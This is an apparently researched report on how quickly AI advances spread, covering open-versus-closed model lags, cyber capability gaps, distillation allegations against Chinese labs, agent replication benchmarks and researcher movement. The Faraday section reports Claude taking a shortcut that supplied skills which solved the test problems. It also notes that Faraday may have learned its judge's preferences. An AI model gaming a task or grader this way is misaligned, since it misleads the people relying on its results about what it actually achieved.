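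Kimi K2.6 was five or eight months behind on the day it came out, depending on how the lag is measured. The eight-month figure is the age of GPT-5, which Kimi outscored. The five-month figure is the time since Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, because Kimi would have topped this table on any day before then.

Dividing the gap in scores by the leading score's yearly rise also gives an estimate of the lag. GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi, and Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap is equivalent to 0.44 years, or a little over five months.

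Measurement error makes the answer less certain. The error range on Kimi's score is 148 to 159, so Kimi may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Treating the two as tied means counting from the release of a clearly better model, which gives a lag of less than five months.

All these estimates count back from the follower's release, because nobody knows yet how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. If analysts looking for a trend group lags by the leader's release date, recent lags look too short, because the slowest followers have not caught up yet and are missing from the data. Grouping by the follower's release date avoids this problem.

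### Open-weight and closed models

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match each score first reached by a closed model, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Individual lags varied much more. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and there was no gap until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

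For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day of the year and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when an open model had to score higher outright to count as caught up. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The rise from three and a half months in the earlier estimate to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed and the earlier interval includes four months.

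Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests with unpublished questions. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, they were 8 to 10 months behind on these private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The analysis set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each one. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

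The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. Some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to score well early by luck.

SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, took 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era. But the halving depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the start of the latest era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released at about the same time, did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

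The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. R1 matched o1 on contest mathematics in January 2025 but was still 12 points behind on SemiAnalysis's mix of tests, so SemiAnalysis measured the lag to May, when DeepSeek's improved version appeared.

### Computer security skills

Governments closely watch how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models in hacking ability, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. That lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

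In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer test, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

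Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the leading open model in this field, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). Epoch AI compared them on a separate security index that it had built from about fifteen benchmarks. It also found a lag of about seven months on an unrelated test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

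A sudden advance by the leaders can widen the gap before any of these figures change. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Later in July it tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved writing an attack on a web browser's software, K3 never gained the ability to run any code it wanted, while the best models did so in about 20.

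### China and the United States

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, leaving out non-Chinese open models barely changed the results after July 2024.

CAISI measures the national gap with a technique from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

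probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting this formula to all the results puts models on one scale, even if they were not all given the same tests.

On this scale, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests:

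| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. But DeepSeek's weaker scores on the less public tests in the table do not prove that it had trained for the public ones, because the two groups of tests also measure different skills.

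CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when using a similar number of tokens, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

### Why a lag is a poor measure of how fast methods spread

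A follower can know all of a leader's methods and still score lower because it has fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. If the compute estimates are right, Moonshot probably got more out of each operation than OpenAI did, through better methods or distillation.

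Release delays distort the lag in the other direction. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months, and SemiAnalysis estimates a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos. If a leader delays its release by 114 days and a follower releases immediately, a measured lag of four months means the follower finished its model almost eight months after the leader. Some closed models are never released, so they are missing from the comparison. Followers have begun to delay releases too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

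Developers can also train models for public tests by building exercises that closely resemble them. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own mix of tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work.

### Distillation

Distillation can shorten a follower's lag even when no method spreads. In the original form of distillation, a developer with full access to a stronger model (the teacher) trains a weaker model (the student) to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. If the teacher assigns one word a 70% chance and another 25%, the student learns from both numbers.

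A rival using a closed model normally sees only the text the model produces. The rival sends the model many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. It can also use the closed model to grade the output of the model it is training.

American complaints about Chinese distillation go back to 2024. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers that year saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini. The White House made its own accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

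On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

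China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry therefore disputed that distillation is wrong more clearly than it denied that the companies did it.

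Neither government has shown how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic's figures count campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese laboratories but do not measure what those laboratories gained.

The reported volume is too small for distillation to have replaced most of the companies' initial training data, but it could matter in later training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 1% of that. Later training needs much less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training R1, which would be 4 billion tokens assuming 5,000 tokens per example. A few billion tokens from a better model could therefore noticeably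 improve how well a model reasons or writes code.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor results at writing attacks fit the distillation allegations. One possible reason is that American models refuse many such requests, which would leave a distiller with few examples to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into other skills.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, that the company is very good at its work. Its GLM series began at Tsinghua University in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Chinese developers have also published their own techniques and adopted each other's, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's. Both explanations could be true, since a skilled team would also get more out of distilled data.

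Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. If he is right, followers should fall further behind as those defenses improve. That would be better evidence for his view than anything now public, provided nothing else, such as the supply of chips, changed at the same time.

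### The "secret sauce" regression

To separate developers' own advantages from compute and shared progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor, to their 809 models. With y as a model's score on their main test, MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, and C as training compute, their equation is:

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

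The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rises more steadily with compute than the score does. The period effect covers progress shared by all developers. The developer effect raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount for every model a company released, and the remainder is specific to each model.

They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%. They then converted each developer effect into an equivalent amount of compute:

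compute factor = 10^(developer effect / β)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.28, for example, gives a factor of 2.3, which means its models did as well as those of a typical small developer with 2.3 times as much compute. Microsoft's factor was about 60.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was particular to individual models. Mertens and colleagues give 14–18% as the developer's overall share, but it reached 34% in one of the smaller samples limited to major developers. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and release date.

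Compute contributed most to the gains among the best models. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, or by about 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. These add up to more than the actual rise because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

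Methods mattered more for small models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed roughly equally to the drop.

The compute figures behind these results have a serious weakness. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute from weights and training tokens, using the standard rule of thumb. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 operations, is about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. They seem to have counted all 671 billion weights, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. This counts much of DeepSeek's efficiency as compute. In a version of the analysis that ends with DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5, compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same β, it would contribute only about 0.5. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain because it relies on a third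 party's guess at the model's size and training data.

A large developer effect can come from data, engineering and teacher models as well as from secret methods. Nvidia, which had the largest effect, made its Minitron models by shrinking a larger model and distilling from it, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to train that larger model. Microsoft, a close second, trained its small Phi models partly on text that other language models had written. Both companies described these techniques publicly, so secrecy alone does not explain their advantage over small developers.

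The estimates are least reliable for the most secretive companies. OpenAI's models appear about ten times as efficient as those of small developers, but the margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would not show how quickly rivals catch up, because it averages over the whole period. A company that kept one technique to itself for two years could have the same developer effect as a company that found a new technique every few months but whose rivals soon adopted each one. If every leading company had found the same technique and kept it secret, none would appear to have an advantage over the others.

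Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Their main results therefore omit the reasoning method that OpenAI had kept secret for at least ten months. When the researchers added those models, compute was still the largest source of progress among the best models, but its share was smaller.

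## Experiments in reproducing research with AI agents

Developers who reproduce a breakthrough differ in skill, money and motive as well as in what they know, so it is hard to tell from past cases how much any one piece of information speeds up a reproduction. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own, make controlled tests possible because experimenters can give the same agent the same task and change only how much they tell it. Developers can also use agents to reproduce a rival's work, so how well agents do this can itself affect how quickly breakthroughs spread.

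### Replicating whole papers

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 leading papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors but may not look at their code. It writes its own program, which the testers run on a fresh machine to check that the results come from the program.

For each paper, the team and one of its authors wrote a marking scheme that breaks the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, each of which an agent either meets or fails. Some concern whether the code looks right, others whether it ran or whether the results match the paper's. The score for a larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, if a requirement has two parts with weights of 3 and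 1, an agent that meets only the first scores 75% on it. A language model marks the attempts because a human expert needs tens of hours for each one.

In the main test, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, or 24.4% when the team prevented it from stopping early. The team also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, PhDs in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the team took the best of three human attempts at each paper but averaged o1's runs.

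Agents have improved a lot since then. PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of the test that checks whether the code looks right but never runs it. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4% on this version. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just ahead of 73.5% for a system called DeepCode. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated, so an agent that scores 73.7% on Code-Dev may still fail to reproduce many of the papers' results.

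Developers also report individual successes. The Decoder reports that when Alibaba (2026) tested its Qwen3.8-Max model, launched in August, the model reproduced a paper's results and improved on them in one case. According to Tabbit's summary of the release notes, this took about 125 hours (about five days) of continuous work, 7,600 lines of code and 33 rounds of training on GPUs. Alibaba chose the example, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But the time is reasonable even by human standards, since an expert would need at least several days to replicate a typical PaperBench paper.

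### How much a hint helps

The NanoGPT speedruns, the contests in which Muon first appeared, allow a more precise test. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) made 19 tasks from successive records. The agent starts with the program that set one record and tries to match the next. Its score is:

fraction of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

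If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup.

The testers gave agents either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a description in words, and a short paper about it. The first row of the table shows average scores across all five search methods they tried, and the other rows show average scores for just one of them.

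| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less |
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Description in words | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and description | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

The pseudocode hints helped o3-mini far more than either kind of prose hint. This fits the history of AlphaFold 3, which several teams approximately reproduced from detailed pseudocode. But R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, possibly because it tried complicated changes and wrote code that crashed.

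In a separate test, errors accumulated when o3-mini had to build each new version on its own previous program instead of the human record. Even with all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. A follower that copies each of a leader's methods imperfectly could fall behind in the same way.

These models date from early 2025, and current agents would probably score much higher. More recent evidence also suggests that agents do better with fuller information. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested agents on 150 tasks from 15 papers and found that a richer record of the research, in a format designed for agents, raised their scores on eight papers, made no difference on five and lowered them on two.

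### Training an agent to replicate

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to work out the details that papers omit. Each of the 310 tasks blacks out one results figure in one of 100 well-known papers. The agent must recreate the figure by running the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. It has the rest of the paper, internet access and 60 minutes on one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip.

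The agent, Faraday, is a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, trained with a variant of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Faraday decides what to investigate and delegates the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. A language model scores each attempt on the figure, its support for the paper's claim, the faithfulness of the experiment, the use of compute and scientific honesty.

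Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 60% of 68 tasks from scientific fields absent from its training. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. It won 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those. All the agents did worse on more recent papers.

Faraday did better partly because it ran experiments properly where the other agents took shortcuts. One task was to test whether an agent could learn skills and then apply them to new problems. Faraday had the agent learn the skills, whereas Claude, in its best attempt, supplied a ready-made set, including some that solved the test problems.

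The scores may exaggerate Faraday's advantage because the same kind of judge provided its training rewards, so Faraday could have learned the judge's preferences. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had selected cases in which the judge scored Faraday well ahead.

Falck and colleagues describe replication as a step towards innovation, because filling in a vague description may take the same skills as designing new experiments. To test this, they invented 20 variations on published experiments, changing either the dataset or the claim. Faraday outscored Codex on 19 of them, though the researchers caution that they never checked the judge's reliability on invented tasks. The result suggests that Faraday can carry out unfamiliar experiments, but it is weak evidence that Faraday could invent a new method, because the variations told the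 agent what claim to test.

### The falling price of GPT-2

An old result can become very cheap to reproduce once the methods, software and data are public. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes cost figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and the creator of nanochat, a public program for training small language models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. A model trained with nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100 chips, at a cost of $73, or about 600 times less.

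Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

- 6-fold from cheaper computing power
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from software better suited to the hardware
- 8-fold from better training text

By this estimate, algorithms and software together account for a 12.5-fold saving, and chips and data together for a 48-fold saving. Byrnes chose the numbers to show the total was plausible, rather than measuring each part. If the estimate for data is right, a follower with modern chips and methods but only GPT-2's original training text would pay about $580.

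The speedruns measure the gains from algorithms and software more cleanly, because contestants all use eight H100s and must reach the same accuracy on the same collection of text. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the time to train a model with 124 million weights fell from 45 minutes to under 3, a speedup of at least 15-fold. At nanochat's price of about $3 per chip-hour, the cost fell from $18 to about $1.20. Each record-holder's program is public, so the next contestant can build on it immediately. Some of the gains may be specific to small models, although Muon also worked on much larger ones.

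### Matrix multiplication in autumn 2026

A mathematical discovery in October 2026 shows how quickly outsiders using AI can reproduce a fully published result. It concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Decades of further work reduced the exponent to 2.371177.

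On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) reports that one day later, on 7 October, Sela Navot, Kunal Marwaha and the paper's own group in Amsterdam each released a Lean proof that reproduced the result. All three proofs were more general than OpenAI's, which covered only complex numbers.

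OpenAI had proved that faster methods exist but had not constructed one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's 13-page argument gives no matrix size at which the result would be competitive. Pass (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* on 30 October, 24 days after the release.

Both proofs exploit the fact that multiplying polynomials is cheap. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients seems to need ab multiplications, but a + b − 1 are enough. Building on one of OpenAI's constructions, Pass found a way to get c + 2 polynomial products, one of them only in part, from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this many times gives matrix algorithms with exponents as close as desired to:

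(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is large, the first logarithm is close to 3/c and the second to 2/c. Their ratio approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use because its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only on matrices far too big for any real computer.

AI helped with at least some of this work. Amanov and colleagues used language models to understand OpenAI's proof and to find their generalisations. Pass used Codex extensively to study the proof and explore possible constructions, though he says the main ideas were his own. Another AI system, Aristotle, then wrote a Lean version of his result in a single run, using about 3,600 lines compared with OpenAI's 20,700. It is unknown how much time the AI saved. OpenAI also made the job unusually easy by publishing a complete, checked proof, and checking a proof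 doesn't require an expensive training run.

### What cheaper AI labour speeds up

Agents mainly shorten the reading, programming and debugging involved in a reproduction. Suppose a team needs three months to build a working version of a rival's method and another three to train a large model with it. If agents make the first part ten times as fast, the total falls from six months to about 3.3. Making that part a hundred times as fast would save only about another week.

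Most of these experiments leave out large-scale training, which is the slow part. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which ran the full version of PaperBench, allowed one Nvidia H20 chip and 24 hours per paper. Falck and colleagues' largest tests used at most eight B300 chips for eight hours, or 64 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 44,000 times as many chip-hours, on less powerful chips.

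Agents provide cheap labour and can try many possible settings at once, which can make up for some missing details. ByteDance's researchers had to find such settings themselves when they reproduced R1's training method. Each attempt still uses compute, and some problems appear only in large models. Agents also can't recover private data that a rival bought or collected from its own users.

### Why reproduction is easier than rediscovery

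A published paper shows that a method works, which problem it solves and what result to expect. A developer trying to rediscover an unpublished method may not know there is anything to find. The developer can spend months on wrong approaches, and can't tell from a failed experiment whether the idea was bad or the program was faulty.

The speedrun tasks without hints are closer to rediscovery, and agents recovered at most 20% of the speedup on average. Even without hints, the agents knew exactly what to improve and could test an idea within an hour. *NatureBench* (2026) describes FIRE-Bench, a test in which agents try to rediscover the findings of machine-learning papers from general questions, but the questions still indicate where to look. Agents may also have seen the answers in their training data.

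The matrix multiplication case shows how large the difference can be. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, combined one principle from OpenAI's proof with a mathematical object that Strassen had described in 1987. For any whole number n, this shows that the exponent is at most:

3 log(n + 1) / log(2n)

With n = 3, the limit is about 2.321, lower than anything researchers had achieved with the standard approach since 1990. Strassen's object had been available for 39 years, but specialists had not found the principle that made it useful. In August 2026, a team that included leading specialists and used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for improving algorithms, lowered the best published exponent by less than 0.0002.

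OpenAI's AI found the principle, so a rival's AI might not have needed decades to find it too. A company could measure how long rediscovery takes by choosing a method it has kept secret and giving agents only what outsiders know, without telling them there is anything to find.

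## Researchers who change employer and what insiders know

A developer that hires someone who worked on a breakthrough may not have to rediscover it or rebuild it from a paper. Researchers often move between the leading AI companies, and news outlets report many of the moves. It is much harder to find out which methods the researchers brought with them.

### What people know that papers leave out

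Some of a researcher's knowledge is practical skill, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. Other knowledge would be easy to write down but hasn't been published. For example, DeepSeek's first paper on R1 left out a setting that ByteDance probably had to rediscover, and anyone from DeepSeek's team could have passed it on in a sentence.

Insiders also know what failed. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A rival that hired one of those staff members could have avoided using its own chips to learn the same thing.

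A new employee can also bring confidence that a method will work, which Google lacked before GPT-3. Someone who has seen the method work can argue for a large training run that managers would otherwise think too risky.

But a researcher who changes employer leaves code, data and chips behind, and Axios points out that research programmes depend on teams that have worked together for a long time. This may be why companies sometimes hire whole groups. According to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, Meta hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office in June 2025.

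### The 2.5-month estimate

In a May 2026 essay, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the value of what insiders know by comparing two hypothetical ways of learning more. In one, he takes a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and learns what its employees normally learn. In the other, he immediately learns everything he would otherwise know some number of months later. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful to him for "making AI go well" if that number were 2.5.

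Shlegeris had asked some staff at AI companies this question, and their median answer was similar. He doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. The answer also depends on a person's existing contacts. Shlegeris already talks to company researchers all the time, and some of them occasionally tell him things that sound like important trade secrets. An outsider without these contacts would presumably gain more from the job.

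Employees do not learn everything about their own company, because companies compartmentalise sensitive work. Even so, Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's. Employees learn about other companies from publications and gossip, as outsiders do, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals.

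The 2.5-month figure is a poor guide to how long a method stays secret. Shlegeris was interested in knowledge relevant to safety, and he considers new algorithms and model designs the least important part of what insiders have known. He gives more weight to how companies train their models' character and deal with misbehaviour. The figure also covers many kinds of information, so a few secrets could have lasted much longer. For example, OpenAI kept the work behind o1 quiet for at least ten months.

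Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. He expects it to grow if one company pulls ahead, for example because its AI systems speed up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and gossip might stop. Faster research would also make each month of inside knowledge worth more. At four times the speed, 2.5 months would contain as much progress as ten months do now. Disclosure laws could offset some of this. California already requires developers to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, though the reports don't have to explain how the models work.

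### Aschenbrenner's warning about San Francisco parties

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from mid-2024, that a spy who wanted the leading companies' secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on what each person could see. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

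Aschenbrenner expected that American companies could gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute if they protected their methods. But he predicted that within 12 to 24 months they would leak key breakthroughs towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to China's government.

That period ended in mid-2026, and public evidence can't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right. He had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and DeepSeek and Moonshot soon had reasoning models. There is no public evidence that either company relied on a leak to build them, though a successful leak might never become public. Chinese models have since stayed months behind American ones, while he expected a gap of years if the secrets were kept. Leaks could explain the smaller gap, but so could publication, distillation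 and independent rediscovery.

The history of o1 counts against the strongest reading of his remark about parties. OpenAI had kept its reasoning work quiet for at least seven months when he published the essays, but no rival released a reasoning model until after OpenAI's announcement. If people were discussing the work at parties, either they left out the important details or their listeners did not act on what they heard.

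Aschenbrenner distinguishes a basic idea, which many employees need to know, from its implementation, which he thinks only dozens need to know in detail. He therefore believes AI companies could protect the implementation. He compares these companies with trading firms, whose employees could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but generally don't.

### Movement between companies in 2025 and 2026

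Two firms that analyse employment data have published figures on staff turnover at the leading companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which counted hires and departures among researchers and advanced engineers.

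| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

If people left at a steady rate, these retention figures mean that Anthropic lost about 11% of the group each year and Meta 20%. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts yearly turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%.

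The hiring ratios are less reliable. SignalFire's 2025 figure for Anthropic, quoted by OODA Loop, was only 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost. The figures probably differ because the two firms counted different groups of staff. A high ratio also doesn't mean that a company's methods are safe, because even a company that hires 22 people for every one who leaves may lose the person who knows its best technique.

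Where people go matters more. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Meta hired especially heavily in mid-2025, when it was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs unit and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made many of the offers personally. Keenable's automated count, based on news reports, found 41 moves between seven leading companies from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Another version of the count found 48 moves, so the totals are rough, and both miss unreported moves. OpenAI responded to recruiters with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

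Other researchers leave to start competitors. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, and three senior colleagues left to found Discovery Loop.

Start-ups lose people in turn. According to Fortune (2026), most young AI companies can't match the cash that larger ones pay, and their shares are a riskier reward. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was returning to OpenAI, according to a press report cited by Axios. When people return to a former employer, each company may learn something from the other.

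### Whether methods moved with them

Anthropic is probably the clearest case of know-how moving with people, since several of its founders had worked on GPT-3. But the public record shows only that they moved and what they had worked on before. It doesn't identify any unpublished technique they took with them, though the Chinchilla result is a possible example.

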